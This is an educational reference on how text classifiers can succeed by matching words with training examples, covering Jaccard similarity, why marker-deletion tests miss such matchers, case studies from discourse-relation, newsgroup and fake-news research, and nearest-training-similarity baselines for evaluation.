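# Word-overlap shortcuts in text classifiers, and how to test whether a classifier generalises to reworded inputs

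## What a word-overlap classifier does and what a test score is meant to show

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, marks each email as spam or not spam. Other classifiers sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, file research papers by subject, or screen messages sent to a chatbot for dangerous requests. A text's class is called its *label*.

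Some classifiers use rules that people wrote by hand, but most learn from examples. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which people attach the correct label to each document in a *training set* and an algorithm learns from those pairs how to label new documents. The goal is *generalisation*, which means correctly labelling texts that were not in the training set.

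A program can get many of those labels right crudely, by checking whether a new text shares most of its words with one it has already seen and reusing the old label. This works well while new texts look like old ones, but fails when somebody expresses the same thing in other words. Either kind of program can get a respectable test score, so an evaluator can't tell them apart from such a score alone.

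### What a held-out test measures

To check for generalisation, developers keep some labelled texts out of training and count how often the finished classifier agrees with the human labels on them. These texts are called the *held-out test set*.

*Memorization vs. Generalization* (Elangovan, He and Verspoor, 2021) describes memorisation at its extreme as a lookup table, which returns the right answer for an exact match and no answer otherwise. A held-out test exposes such a table because it labels every training text correctly but fails on new ones. If the table also accepts near matches, it can correctly label a test text that differs from a training text by two or three words. Its score then rises, although the program still has not learned what defines the class. The paper treats generalisation as a matter of how much variation from the lookup table a model can handle. On this view, a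 test score is evidence of generalisation only to the extent that the test texts differ from the training texts.

Researchers commonly shuffle a dataset and split it at random. Training and test texts then come from the same source in the same proportions, so the score is a fair estimate of accuracy on further texts from that source, but not on texts from elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy problem in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their location. At least three rules fit the original pictures (the shape, the position,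 and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on pictures of the same kind could have shown which one the network had learned.

### Tokens and Jaccard similarity

To measure how much two texts overlap, a program first splits them into countable units, here called *tokens*. A token is usually a lower-cased word. (Usage varies. In *Words and Tokens*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) now try to reserve "token" for the word fragments that language models process. They call distinct words word *types* and running words word *instances*.) The overlap measures discussed here mostly use the set of distinct tokens, so they ignore word order and count "the" once even if it appears three times in a text.

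*Jaccard similarity* is the number of distinct tokens two texts share, divided by the number of distinct tokens in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It runs from 0 for texts with no token in common to 1 for texts with identical token sets. Suppose the training set of a filter for fraudulent payment requests includes the message "please wire the payment to this account today", whose 8 tokens form set $A$. A colleague then writes an innocent message, "please send the payment to my account", whose 7 tokens form set $B$.

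- Shared tokens: please, the, payment, to, account, so $|A \cap B| = 5$.
- Tokens in either: $|A \cup B| = 8 + 7 - 5 = 10$.
- Similarity: $J(A,B) = 5/10 = 0.5$.

Several other measures are closely related to Jaccard similarity. The *overlap coefficient* divides the number of shared tokens by the size of the smaller set, here 5/7 or about 0.71, and reaches 1 whenever all of one text's words occur in the other. *Cosine similarity*, which Elangovan and colleagues use, compares lists of word counts. For plain token sets, it divides the number of shared tokens by the geometric mean of the two set sizes, here giving about 0.67. *Shingles*, or word n-grams, are runs of $n$ consecutive words, and applying the Jaccard formula to them takes some account of word order. The two messages share only 2 of their 11 distinct two-word runs, for a similarity of 0.18. These measures can give very different results,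 so a similarity figure means little unless its author also reports the measure.

### The overlap matcher

A *stored example* is a labelled training text that a classifier keeps and compares new inputs with. An *overlap matcher* is a classifier that does nothing beyond this comparison:

1. Turn the incoming text and every stored example of the class into sets of tokens.
2. Compute the similarity between the incoming text and each stored example.
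3. Take the highest of those similarities.
4. Flag the incoming text if that value is at or above a set threshold, and otherwise let it pass.

With stored examples $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and threshold $\theta$, the matcher flags a text with token set $X$ exactly when $\max_i J(X, A_i) \geq \theta$. One close match is enough, even if the other stored examples look nothing like the text.

The first three steps can also measure how much test inputs overlap with the training data. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) built a classifier for unsafe chatbot requests and checked whether its scores on other datasets could come from surface overlap. For each test request, they computed the Jaccard similarity with every training request, whatever its label, and kept the maximum. This maximum is the test input's *nearest-training similarity*.

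*Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (Opitz, 2023) tests a classifier similar to the matcher, written in a few lines of code. The program strips punctuation, lower-cases the text, removes words of three letters or fewer, and computes $1 - J$ as the distance from a new document to every training document. It then gives the new document the most common label among its nearest neighbours. It has no threshold, so every document gets a label. The program came much closer to BERT, a widely used neural language model, on some tasks than on others. Using only the nearest neighbour, it labelled 93.0% of documents correctly on Reuters-8, a set of news stories in eight topics, where BERT reached 98.2%. On 20News, a set of posts from twenty online discussion groups, it reached 61.9% and BERT reached 86.8%.

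On a Filipino dataset, the single-neighbour version scored 99.7%, but Opitz put that dataset's results in brackets because its test and training data appeared to be identical, presumably through a loading error. A matcher is almost always right when the test text itself is among its stored examples. Most leakage of this sort involves near-copies rather than exact ones, which makes it easier to miss.

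### Shortcuts, markers, paraphrases and counterfactuals

Word overlap with stored texts is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the task is about, so it fails on other data. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass under them and miss a cow on a beach. They also describe a student who learns the history book by rote and gets a good grade on a multiple-choice exam. The exam is as much at fault as the student, because rote learning is enough to answer its questions.

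A *surface marker* is a word or phrase that often accompanies a class but doesn't define it. "Urgent" is a marker of fraudulent payment requests, though many honest invoices also contain the word and a fraudster can leave it out. Jurafsky and Martin mention that the open-source spam filter SpamAssassin has a hand-written feature for phrases like "urgent reply". In the safety setting, Islam and Surdeanu contrast "How to kill someone?" with "How to kill a computer process?". Both requests contain the alarming word "kill", but only the first is dangerous.

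*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly a marker can mislead a model. The experimenters planted the word "honestly" in short texts labelled with one of four emotions. They added it to all the excited texts, none of the neutral ones, and the amusement and joy texts at rates in between. BERT, trained on these texts, scored 91.4% on test texts with the same pattern. When the experimenters reversed the pattern in the test texts, accuracy dropped to 20.3%, worse than picking one of the four emotions at random. The planting was deliberate and as strong as the design allowed, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what would happen with natural data. But the 91.4% came from a proper held-out test, which did not reveal how much the model relied on the planted word.

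To find a classifier's shortcuts, an evaluator has to test the classifier itself, not just inspect its training set. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out that this alone does not establish that a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. They therefore edited candidate patterns out of the sentences and checked whether the predictions changed. Of ten patterns, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa, a related model with the same training data, depended on six.

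Two kinds of rewording do most of the work in such tests. A *paraphrase* keeps the meaning and the label while changing the words. A *counterfactual*, in the sense used here, is a small edit that reverses the correct label and keeps most of the words. (Terminology differs here too: Ravuru and Srivastava use "counterfactual" for edits that remove a pattern and *preserve* the label.) Compare three incoming messages with the stored fraud example from above, "please wire the payment to this account today":

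| Incoming message | Correct label | Shared tokens / tokens in either | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| please send the payment to my account | genuine | 5 / 10 | 0.50 |
| before tonight, move what we owe into the bank details below | fraud (paraphrase) | 1 / 18 | 0.06 |
| please do not wire the payment to this account today | genuine (counterfactual) | 8 / 10 | 0.80 |

An overlap matcher with a threshold of 0.5 and this one stored example gets all three messages wrong. It flags the colleague's message and the warning, and lets the reworded fraud through. No threshold gets all three right, because the only fraudulent message has the lowest similarity. Real datasets also contain unplanned pairs like the counterfactual. In a standard collection of film-review snippets, Elangovan and colleagues found the training text "good movie" and the test text "it's still not a good movie". Their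 measure scores the pair as 100% similar because it first discards very common words, including "not".

### Two things called "lexical overlap"

The phrase "lexical overlap" has two senses in research on this subject, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

Some tasks give the classifier two texts at once. In natural language inference, it has to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. In paraphrase detection, it has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. A model may then rely on the number of words the two texts share. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) uses "lexical overlap" in this sense, defining it as a simple match of words between two texts. One of its test pairs is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" The questions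 have different meanings but use the same words, so a model that relies on overlap calls them paraphrases, even if nothing resembling either question appeared in its training data.

For an overlap matcher, the relevant overlap is between a test input and the training set, which is how Islam and Surdeanu use "lexical overlap". The input can be a single text rather than a pair, and the same message can have high or low overlap depending on which examples are in the training set. The rest of this reference covers overlap with the training set and includes premise-and-hypothesis experiments only where their methods also apply, as they do for counterfactual tests.

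### How a trained model can match words without storing texts

A few lines of algebra show that this also applies to the simplest trained classifiers, even though they keep a list of numerical weights and no training texts.

Write each text as a vector $x$ with a 1 for every vocabulary word it contains and a 0 for every word it lacks. A linear classifier scores the text by adding up one weight per word, $w \cdot x$, plus a constant. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from some initial weights (say zero) and corrects them in small steps. For a linear model each correction is a sum of multiples of the training vectors, so the final weights are one too: $w = \sum_i a_i x_i$, where $a_i$ is typically positive for examples of the class and negative for the rest. Substituting this into the score gives

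$$w \cdot x = \sum_i a_i \,(x_i \cdot x) = \sum_i a_i \,|A_i \cap X|$$

because the product of two such vectors simply counts the words they share. The developer can delete the training texts, and the classifier will go on computing a weighted count of the words each new input has in common with every one of them. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) makes the same point for linear models in general, whose predictions can be rewritten as a direct comparison with previously seen examples.

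The linear model differs slightly from the overlap matcher because it sums over all examples instead of taking the best match, and it doesn't divide by the size of the union. The difference is smaller for methods whose similarity measure drops quickly with distance, because the nearest few examples contribute most of the sum.

This is less settled for deep networks. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that a model trained by gradient descent also makes predictions of the form $\sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b$, where $K$ measures the similarity between the new input and training example $i$. The proof holds in the limit of very small training steps, and the coefficients $a_i$ depend on the input, so the resemblance to an ordinary similarity-based classifier is looser than the formula suggests. More importantly, $K$ no longer counts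 shared words but measures whether changes to the network's weights during training would have moved its outputs on both inputs in the same way. That similarity could follow meaning, wording, or a mixture of the two. The theorem doesn't determine which of these a particular network has learned, so finding out requires testing it on inputs that are similar in wording but not in meaning, or the reverse.

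## Why tests that delete surface markers do not catch an overlap matcher

In a *marker-deletion test*, an evaluator removes surface markers from known examples, leaves the other words unchanged, and checks whether the classifier still gives the right label. For a fraud filter, this might mean cutting "urgent", "immediately" and "today" from fifty fraudulent payment requests and counting how many the filter still flags. A filter that reacts only to those words will miss the edited messages, so one that still flags them must be using something else. That could be the rest of the message, which the filter may have stored word for word.

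We can calculate exactly how many words an evaluator can delete from a stored example before an overlap matcher stops flagging it.

### Deleting words and replacing words

Take a stored example with $n$ distinct tokens and delete $k$ of them to make a test input. Every token left in the test input also occurs in the stored example, so the two texts share $n-k$ tokens. The stored example still contains all $n$, so the number of tokens in either text stays at $n$. The Jaccard similarity (shared tokens divided by tokens in either) is therefore

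$$J_{\text{delete}} = \frac{n-k}{n}$$

A matcher with threshold $t$ (written $\theta$ above) flags the input as long as $k \le (1-t)\,n$.

Now replace $r$ of the tokens with words that the stored example doesn't contain. The two texts share $n-r$ tokens, just as they would after $r$ deletions. But each new word also adds one to the number of tokens in either text, which rises to $n+r$:

$$J_{\text{replace}} = \frac{n-r}{n+r}$$

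For a flag, this has to be at least $t$, so $n-r \ge t(n+r)$. Rearranging gives $r \le n(1-t)/(1+t)$.

At a threshold of 0.5, the matcher survives the deletion of half the words but the replacement of only a third. The limits for other thresholds are:

| Threshold | Share of words an evaluator can delete | Share an evaluator can replace | Limits for a 13-word message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | delete 6, replace 4 |
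| 0.6 | 40% | 25% | delete 5, replace 3 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 18% | delete 3, replace 2 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 11% | delete 2, replace 1 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5% | delete 1, replace 0 |

The deletion limit is $1+t$ times the replacement limit, so it is never more than twice as large. Replacing a word is therefore only somewhat harder for the matcher than deleting one. Deletion tests are easy mostly because they change few words. Deleting every marker on a list might remove two words from a thirteen-word message, while a thorough paraphrase replaces ten or eleven.

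Both formulas are special cases of $(n-k)/(n+m)$, the similarity after the evaluator deletes $k$ tokens and adds $m$ new ones. With no deletions and a threshold of 0.5, the evaluator can add as many new words as the message already had, and the matcher will still flag it.

These limits assume a single stored example. Storing more examples can raise an input's highest similarity but never lower it, so the matcher always flags an input within the limits, however large the training set is. It may also flag an input beyond them if that input resembles another stored example.

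### A worked example

Suppose the filter has stored the fraudulent message "URGENT please transfer the outstanding invoice payment to our new bank account today". It has 13 distinct tokens. Three new messages arrive:

| Incoming message | Correct label | Jaccard similarity | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| please transfer the outstanding invoice payment to our new bank account | fraud (markers deleted) | 11/13 = 0.85 | 11/11 = 1.00 |
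| Kindly wire what you owe us into the replacement account before this evening | fraud (paraphrase) | 2/24 = 0.08 | 2/13 = 0.15 |
| Please do not transfer the outstanding invoice payment to our new bank account | genuine (a warning) | 11/15 = 0.73 | 11/13 = 0.85 |

A marker-deletion test would contain the first message, which drops "urgent" and "today". Dropping them barely changes the matcher's score. The paraphrase makes the same fraudulent request but keeps only "the" and "account", so in the formula it replaces 11 of the 13 words. The warning replaces only two, because it drops "urgent" and "today" and adds "do" and "not".

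The threshold would have to be about 0.08 to catch the paraphrase and above 0.73 to let the warning through. As with the payment messages in the previous section, no threshold does both. A threshold of 0.08 would be useless anyway, because it would flag a 13-word message for sharing only "the" and "to" with the stored example.

With a threshold of 0.8, however, a program that only counts shared words gets the first and third messages right and fails only on the paraphrase. It can therefore still get a perfect score on a test that combines marker deletion with a few negated messages.

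This can also happen when the test input is not taken from the stored examples. Suppose the test input is a near-copy that ends "by Friday" where the stored message ends "today". The two messages share 12 of 15 tokens, for a similarity of 0.80. Deleting "by Friday" as a marker of urgency raises the similarity to 12/13, or 0.92, because words that occur only in the test input lower the similarity. Deleting "urgent" as well reduces it to 11/13, or 0.85, which is still higher than the original 0.80. If the developer also strips markers from the training set, as people often do when they clean a whole dataset, both messages shrink to the same 11 tokens and the similarity becomes 1.

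Other similarity measures fall even less when words are deleted. After a deletion, the test input is the smaller set and all of its tokens are shared, so the overlap coefficient stays at 1 as long as any word is left. A message cut down to "the" would still count as a perfect match. Cosine similarity on token sets falls to $\sqrt{1-k/n}$ when $k$ of $n$ words are deleted, so at a threshold of 0.5 the matcher still finds a match with three quarters of the words gone. When $r$ words are replaced by the same number of new ones, both measures equal $(n-r)/n$, and the matcher still finds a match with half the words replaced.

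### What passing or failing a deletion test establishes

If a classifier flags a message both with and without "urgent", its decision on that message doesn't depend on "urgent" alone. Some filters do depend on a single word or header, and deleting it is a quick way to find them.

The result doesn't show whether the decision depends on the nature of the request, overlap with a stored example, or another marker that wasn't on the evaluator's list. Deleting markers one at a time can also miss markers that do affect the decision. If a filter flags every message that contains either "urgent" or "today", deleting only one of them from a message with both changes nothing, so each word looks irrelevant.

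A failed test is also easy to misinterpret. An overlap matcher with a threshold of 0.9 stops flagging the invoice message when "urgent" and "today" are deleted, because the similarity drops to 0.85. Deleting "the" and "our" would have the same effect, because the deletion formula depends only on the number of words deleted. An evaluator who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the filter was relying on the language of urgency.

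A simple control is therefore to delete the same number of other words from each message and compare the results. The evaluator can also delete the words that make the message a payment request. Without "transfer", "outstanding", "invoice", "payment", "bank" and "account", the invoice message becomes "urgent please the to our new today". It no longer contains a request, but its similarity to the stored example is 7/13, or 0.54, so a matcher with a threshold of 0.5 still flags it. Results for a trained classifier will be less clear, because it gives different words different weights and may react unpredictably to garbled text. Still, if its confidence is as high for the garbled message as for the original, it probably wasn't responding to the request itself.

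### Discourse connectives

Researchers who study *discourse relations* (or rhetorical relations) encountered the limits of marker deletion about twenty years ago. These are the links between sentences, such as when one sentence explains the previous one or contrasts with it. Writers sometimes signal them with a connective such as "because" or "but", and sometimes leave readers to infer them.

Hand-labelling such relations is slow. In their 2002 paper *An Unsupervised Approach to Recognizing Discourse Relations*, Marcu and Echihabi proposed using the connectives to label examples automatically. They searched about 41 million English sentences for simple patterns. For instance, they paired each sentence beginning with "But" with the sentence before it and labelled the pair as a contrast. These patterns gave them nearly 3.9 million contrasts, and between roughly 0.9 and 1.8 million examples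 each of explanation, condition and elaboration. They also made two million unrelated pairs from sentences that weren't next to each other.

They then deleted the connectives before training, because a classifier could otherwise just learn that "if" and "then" indicate a condition, which would amount to rediscovering the search patterns. Their classifiers instead used pairs of words, one from each side of the relation. For example, "good" in one sentence and "fails" in the next might suggest a contrast.

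Marcu and Echihabi made most of their test examples the same way as the training examples. On these, the best two-way classifier was right 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that chose among all six categories scored 49.7%, against a baseline of 16.7%.

They also tried some relations that human annotators had identified in ordinary text, this time leaving the connectives in the training data. A classifier for telling contrasts from elaborations found 123 of the 177 contrasts that had no connective. However, its overall accuracy on the two relations was 64%, while always answering "elaboration" would have scored 88%. This implies that it mislabelled about 660 elaborations as contrasts.

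Sporleder and Lascarides (2008), in *Using automatically labelled examples to classify rhetorical relations*, tested more directly whether this kind of training carries over to natural text. Sporleder describes the experiments in detail in *Manually vs. Automatically Labelled Data in Discourse Relation Classification*. The pair collected about 72,000 automatically labelled examples of five relations (contrast, explanation, result, summary and continuation), with the connectives deleted. For comparison, they hand-labelled 1,051 examples from news articles in which the writer had used no connective or only an ambiguous one. They trained two quite different classifiers, a copy of Marcu and Echihabi's word-pair model and a model that used 41 linguistic features, including sentence length, verb tense and parts of speech.

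| Training examples | Test examples | Word-pair model | Feature-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| connectives deleted | connectives deleted | 42% | 61% |
| connectives deleted | naturally unmarked | about 26% | about 26% |
| 500 hand-labelled, naturally unmarked | naturally unmarked | not given | 40% |

Choosing a relation at random would score 20%. The better classifier scored three times that on text whose connectives had been deleted, but barely above 20% on text that never had clear ones. Just under 140 hand-labelled examples were as useful for training as all 72,000 automatically labelled ones.

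This is evidence that a score on marker-deleted examples can be a very poor guide to performance on natural ones, even when the classifier has never seen the test examples. It isn't evidence that the classifiers matched stored texts, since neither was an overlap matcher. One of the shortcuts that Sporleder describes relied on sentence boundaries rather than vocabulary. In the automatically labelled data, continuations almost always ran across two sentences, because of how writers use the connectives that signal them. The feature-based model therefore learned to predict a continuation only when there was a sentence boundary. Deleting the connectives left that boundary in place, but continuations in natural text often fall within a single sentence.

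A manual check found errors in only 2% of the automatically labelled sample, so poor labelling doesn't explain the drop. The difficulty of the task doesn't explain it either. In a later paper, *Lexical Models to Identify Unmarked Discourse Relations*, Sporleder trained and tested classifiers on separate portions of the same 1,051 natural examples. Classifiers that saw only the dictionary forms of the words reached 43% to 46%, and human annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. Classifiers could clearly learn something from the words, but the marker-deleted examples were poor training data for it.

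### When deletion changes the correct label

A marker-deletion test normally keeps the original label after the edit, which only makes sense if the remaining text still justifies that label. *Exploiting Linguistic Cues to Classify Rhetorical Relations*, an earlier paper by Sporleder and Lascarides, states this assumption explicitly and tests it on a small scale. Three trained annotators labelled 50 examples without connectives, some of which had never had any of the four relations on offer. The remaining text was often enough to identify the expected answer, but far from always. The annotators chose it 71% of the time on average, doing best on results (90%) and contrasts (83%) but reaching only 57% on summaries.

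In *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?*, Liu, Wan and Strube (2024) showed that deleting a connective can change the relation between sentences, which partly explains the poor transfer. They took 100 examples with connectives from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a standard hand-labelled collection, deleted the connectives, and had two trained students label what was left. In 37 cases the new label differed from the original. One example reports that a bank's stock plummeted and that *then* its management recommended suspending dividends. "Then" makes the relation one of time, but without it the recommendation looks like the reason the stock plummeted. In other cases the text became ambiguous or no longer had an obvious relation.

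Some of those 37 changes may be ordinary disagreement between annotators, since the two students didn't always agree with each other. To look beyond a small sample, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on text without connectives and compared its predictions on each example with and without the connective. About 30% of predictions changed when the writer had used the connective, but only about 5% changed when annotators had supplied one that the writer left out. Part of the 30% could be due to unfamiliar input, since the classifier had never seen connectives in training. But that would also apply to the second group, where far fewer predictions changed.

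When tested on relations that naturally have no connective, classifiers trained on connective-deleted examples did worse than those trained on naturally unmarked ones. Their performance was measured by the *F1 score*, which combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, here on a scale from 0 to 100. On version 2.0 of the treebank, training on connective-deleted examples gave an F1 of 41.5, and training on naturally unmarked ones gave 59.7. On version 3.0, the scores were 45.3 and 67.2.

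Liu and colleagues then filtered out training examples that seemed to depend heavily on their connective, and trained the classifier to guess the missing connective as well as the relation. This raised the scores to 51.3 and 51.0, so changed labels are one cause of the problem, but a good part of the gap remains, especially on version 3.0. They suspect that differences in sentence structure and in how common each relation is also contribute.

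The same thing can happen in a fraud test. Suppose an evaluator treats "new" as a marker, because fraudsters so often mention a new bank account, and deletes it from the invoice message along with "urgent" and "today". The result is "please transfer the outstanding invoice payment to our bank account", which no longer mentions the change of account that made the original suspicious and could be an ordinary reminder from a supplier. The edited message still has a similarity of 10/13, or 0.77, so a matcher with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. If the test keeps the label "fraud", it credits the matcher for what is probably a false alarm and penalises a better classifier for letting the message through. Evaluators should therefore have somebody relabel the edited texts without seeing the originals.

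A similar problem arises in sarcasm research, where many datasets treat a tweet as sarcastic if its author added a tag such as "#sarcasm", and researchers then remove the tag. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) looked at one dataset in which annotators had judged the tweets without the tags. The annotators labelled 58% of the 831 originally tagged tweets as not sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy use this to question whether outside annotators can recognise what an author meant. They also note that some authors may add the tag because readers would miss the sarcasm without it, in which case removing the tag removes the evidence for the label.

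They then collected 4,484 tweets whose writers had labelled them as sarcastic or not. Detection models with F1 scores of up to 0.874 on earlier datasets reached at most 0.364 on these. Not all of that drop is due to tags, because some of the earlier datasets used other labelling methods, the new one contains far fewer sarcastic tweets than non-sarcastic ones, and human annotators scored only 0.616 on it.

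### Newsgroup posts without their headers

Deleting surface markers did expose a problem in one well-known case, the 20 Newsgroups collection, which Opitz also used. Its roughly 18,000 raw posts include headers, signatures and quotations from earlier messages, all of which can reveal the discussion group.

scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a guide from the makers of a popular machine-learning library, demonstrates this with four groups, on atheism, religion, computer graphics and space. A naive Bayes classifier trained on the full posts got an F1 score of 0.882 on later posts. When the guide's authors stripped headers, signatures and quotations from the test posts, the score fell to 0.773. Stripping them from the training posts as well made almost no further difference (0.770).

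The words the classifier relied on explain some of the drop. For atheism, they included "keith", "livesey" and "caltech". A later scikit-learn example, *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, traces "caltech" to the email address of a regular participant whom others kept quoting. A classifier with such features is partly recognising who is talking, so it would work poorly on posts from other years, when other people were arguing about atheism.

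The drop of about 0.11 doesn't measure the problem alone, though, because stripping headers and quotations removes some legitimate evidence as well as names and addresses. Headers include subject lines, which often state the topic, and quotations are usually about the topic too.

The stripping is also incomplete, so the remaining 0.77 does not measure how well the classifier recognises topics either. The scikit-learn example includes a warning that the filter is far from perfect. To find signatures, the filter looks for a single line at the end of the post, set apart by a blank line or dashes. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (2014) reports what this missed. The paper's method for finding groups of related variables picked out sets of words that perfectly identified individual authors, such as one who ended every post with the same saying about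 scepticism. A long signature like that gives an overlap matcher many shared tokens to match.

Even a perfect filter for signatures would leave the authors' favourite words and phrases in the body of the posts. This matters more than it might seem, because a few people wrote much of the collection. According to *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024), a critical study of how researchers use standard datasets, 3% of the authors account for about a third of the text. The same study found that more than 16.5% of all lines are quotations from other messages. A test post can therefore repeat whole paragraphs from a training post, and any quotation that the filter fails to recognise will still be there after stripping. (Filters for near-duplicates can help with this, and come up later with the splitting of data.)

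### Large-scale deletion

Researchers still use marker deletion to argue that a dataset is free of giveaways. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) tests classifiers that sort diplomatic cables into sensitive and non-sensitive. Some cables stated their secrecy level in phrases like "this cable is classified SECRET". The researchers removed these phrases and then checked which words a simple classifier relied on most. All were generic English words, which the paper presents as confirmation that the removal had worked.

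It does confirm that the explicit secrecy labels were gone from those word lists. But the remaining generic words could still reflect which embassy wrote a cable or which standard form it followed, and an overlap matcher does very well on standard forms. The researchers did check one alternative explanation, that document length alone could predict the label, and found that length did much worse than their models. A word matcher would have been a natural addition to that check.

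*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026), a study of fake news detection, shows that a classifier's score can stay misleadingly high even after extensive deletion of surface markers. It examines a popular collection of about 45,000 articles, in which the genuine articles all come from Reuters and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on this collection. However, the name "Reuters" occurs in 99.2% of the genuine articles and almost none of the fake ones, and a classifier given only each article's subject category got a perfect F1 score.

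Verma removed the categories, the agency's name and 6,251 duplicate articles. The F1 score of a linear classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 highest-weighted individual words still left it at 0.926. An evaluator who treated this as a marker-deletion test might conclude that the classifier had learned more than a list of suspicious words.

The classifier had learned the house style of a news agency, which was spread thinly over thousands of ordinary words. As the previous section showed, a linear classifier's score is a weighted count of shared words, so removing the most predictive words still leaves all the others to add up. That style also didn't indicate whether an article was true. On LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims rated by fact-checkers, Verma's classifiers ranked false claims above true ones only slightly more often than chance (0.54 to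 0.57, where 0.5 is random). None of them beat always guessing the more common label.

LIAR is a harsh comparison because its short claims look very different from full news articles, and even a good detector would probably lose accuracy. Verma's other experiment stayed within the original collection but trained the classifiers on some topics and tested them on others. The drop was smaller but still clear. The linear classifier's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above genuine ones, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. DistilBERT, a compact neural language model, scored better on the ordinary test, with an F1 of 0.9993, but it lost 12.9 points of average precision when the topics changed, compared with 5.2 for the linear classifier.

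## Measuring similarity to the training set and running a word matcher as a baseline

An overlap matcher passes a marker-deletion test because the edited inputs stay close to its stored examples. An ordinary held-out test can have the same weakness without anybody intending it. Before building a new test, an evaluator should therefore measure how close the existing test inputs are to the training set, and find out what a program that only matches words would score on them. This requires the training texts, the test texts and the classifier's predictions. (An outsider who can't get the training texts can at least ask the developer for the results.)

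### Computing nearest-training similarity

For each test input, the evaluator computes the similarity to the nearest training example and records that example and its label. The evaluator then plots the similarities as a histogram and reads the most similar pairs. With 1,000 test inputs and 100,000 training examples, computing the similarities takes 100 million comparisons of small sets, which a laptop can handle.

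The whole distribution of similarity scores matters more than the average. Islam and Surdeanu reported their scores in ten bands, after removing very common words. In one experiment they trained on WildGuardMix and tested on AEGIS2.0, two separately published collections of chatbot requests with safety labels. About 58% of the test requests had a similarity below 0.3 to their nearest training request, and Islam and Surdeanu concluded that overlap between their datasets was limited. However, 10.2% of the requests scored 0.9 or more, while only 0.7% scored between 0.7 and 0.9. The high-scoring group probably consists of copied texts, since chance resemblance would tail off gradually. The average similarity, roughly 0.35, would have hidden this group. When they trained on AEGIS2.0 and tested on WildGuardMix instead, almost no request scored above 0.7, so an evaluator has to repeat the measurement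 for each choice of training and test set.

Simple arithmetic limits how much such a cluster can inflate a score. If a share $s$ of the test inputs are near-copies, overall accuracy is

$$a = s\,a_{\text{near}} + (1-s)\,a_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose a classifier scores 82% on a test set where 10.2% of the items are near-copies of training examples. Even if it gets every near-copy right, its accuracy on the rest is (82 − 10.2)/89.8, or about 80%. If 60% of the items were near-copies, a classifier with the same score could be right on only 55% of the rest.

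### Accuracy in each similarity band

The evaluator groups the test inputs by their similarity to the nearest training example and computes accuracy within each group. Here are invented results for a fraud filter on 1,000 messages, half of them fraudulent in every group. The matcher in the last column gives each message the label of its nearest training example.

| Nearest-training similarity | Messages | Filter correct | Matcher correct |
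|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 600 | 588 (98%) | 582 (97%) |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 250 | 225 (90%) | 215 (86%) |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 100 | 70 (70%) | 60 (60%) |
| below 0.2 | 50 | 28 (56%) | 26 (52%) |
| all | 1,000 | 911 (91%) | 883 (88%) |

A developer could truthfully advertise this filter as 91% accurate, even though it does little better than a coin toss on messages unlike any in the training set.

The accuracy estimate for the bottom band is also the least certain. With 28 of 50 correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 69%, so the filter might be useless there or moderately good. A random test set often has few inputs in the band that matters most, and the only fix is to collect or write more of them. Bands can also differ in their mix of classes. If 90% of the low-similarity messages were genuine, a filter that never flagged anything would score 90% on them, so the evaluator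 should report accuracy for each class separately.

### What the matcher's score means

The matcher's column needs no extra computation, because the evaluator has already recorded the label of each nearest example. The matcher is right whenever that label is the correct one. (A matcher with a threshold needs one more decision. The evaluator should set the threshold on training or validation data, since tuning it on the test set flatters the baseline.)

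If the matcher scores close to the classifier, the test gives no evidence that the classifier does more than match words, but it doesn't prove that the classifier is a matcher. In the invented example, the matcher gets 117 messages wrong. The filter might get 30 of those right and make 2 mistakes that the matcher didn't, or it could get 85 right and make 57 new mistakes. It would score 911 in both cases, but in the second it would behave very differently from a matcher. Scoring the classifier separately on the inputs that the matcher gets wrong helps to tell these cases apart.

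Opitz's experiments from 2023 show how much the gap depends on the dataset. Besides the two English collections described earlier, he ran his Jaccard nearest-neighbour program on several others and compared it with published scores for BERT, which had been trained on the same data:

| Dataset | Word matcher, one neighbour | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| KinyarwandaNews | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| KirundiNews | 87.0% | 87.9% |
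| SwahiliNews | 84.1% | 89.7% |
| Reuters-52 (news in 52 topics) | 86.7% | 96.0% |
| Ohsumed (medical abstracts) | 38.5% | 74.1% |

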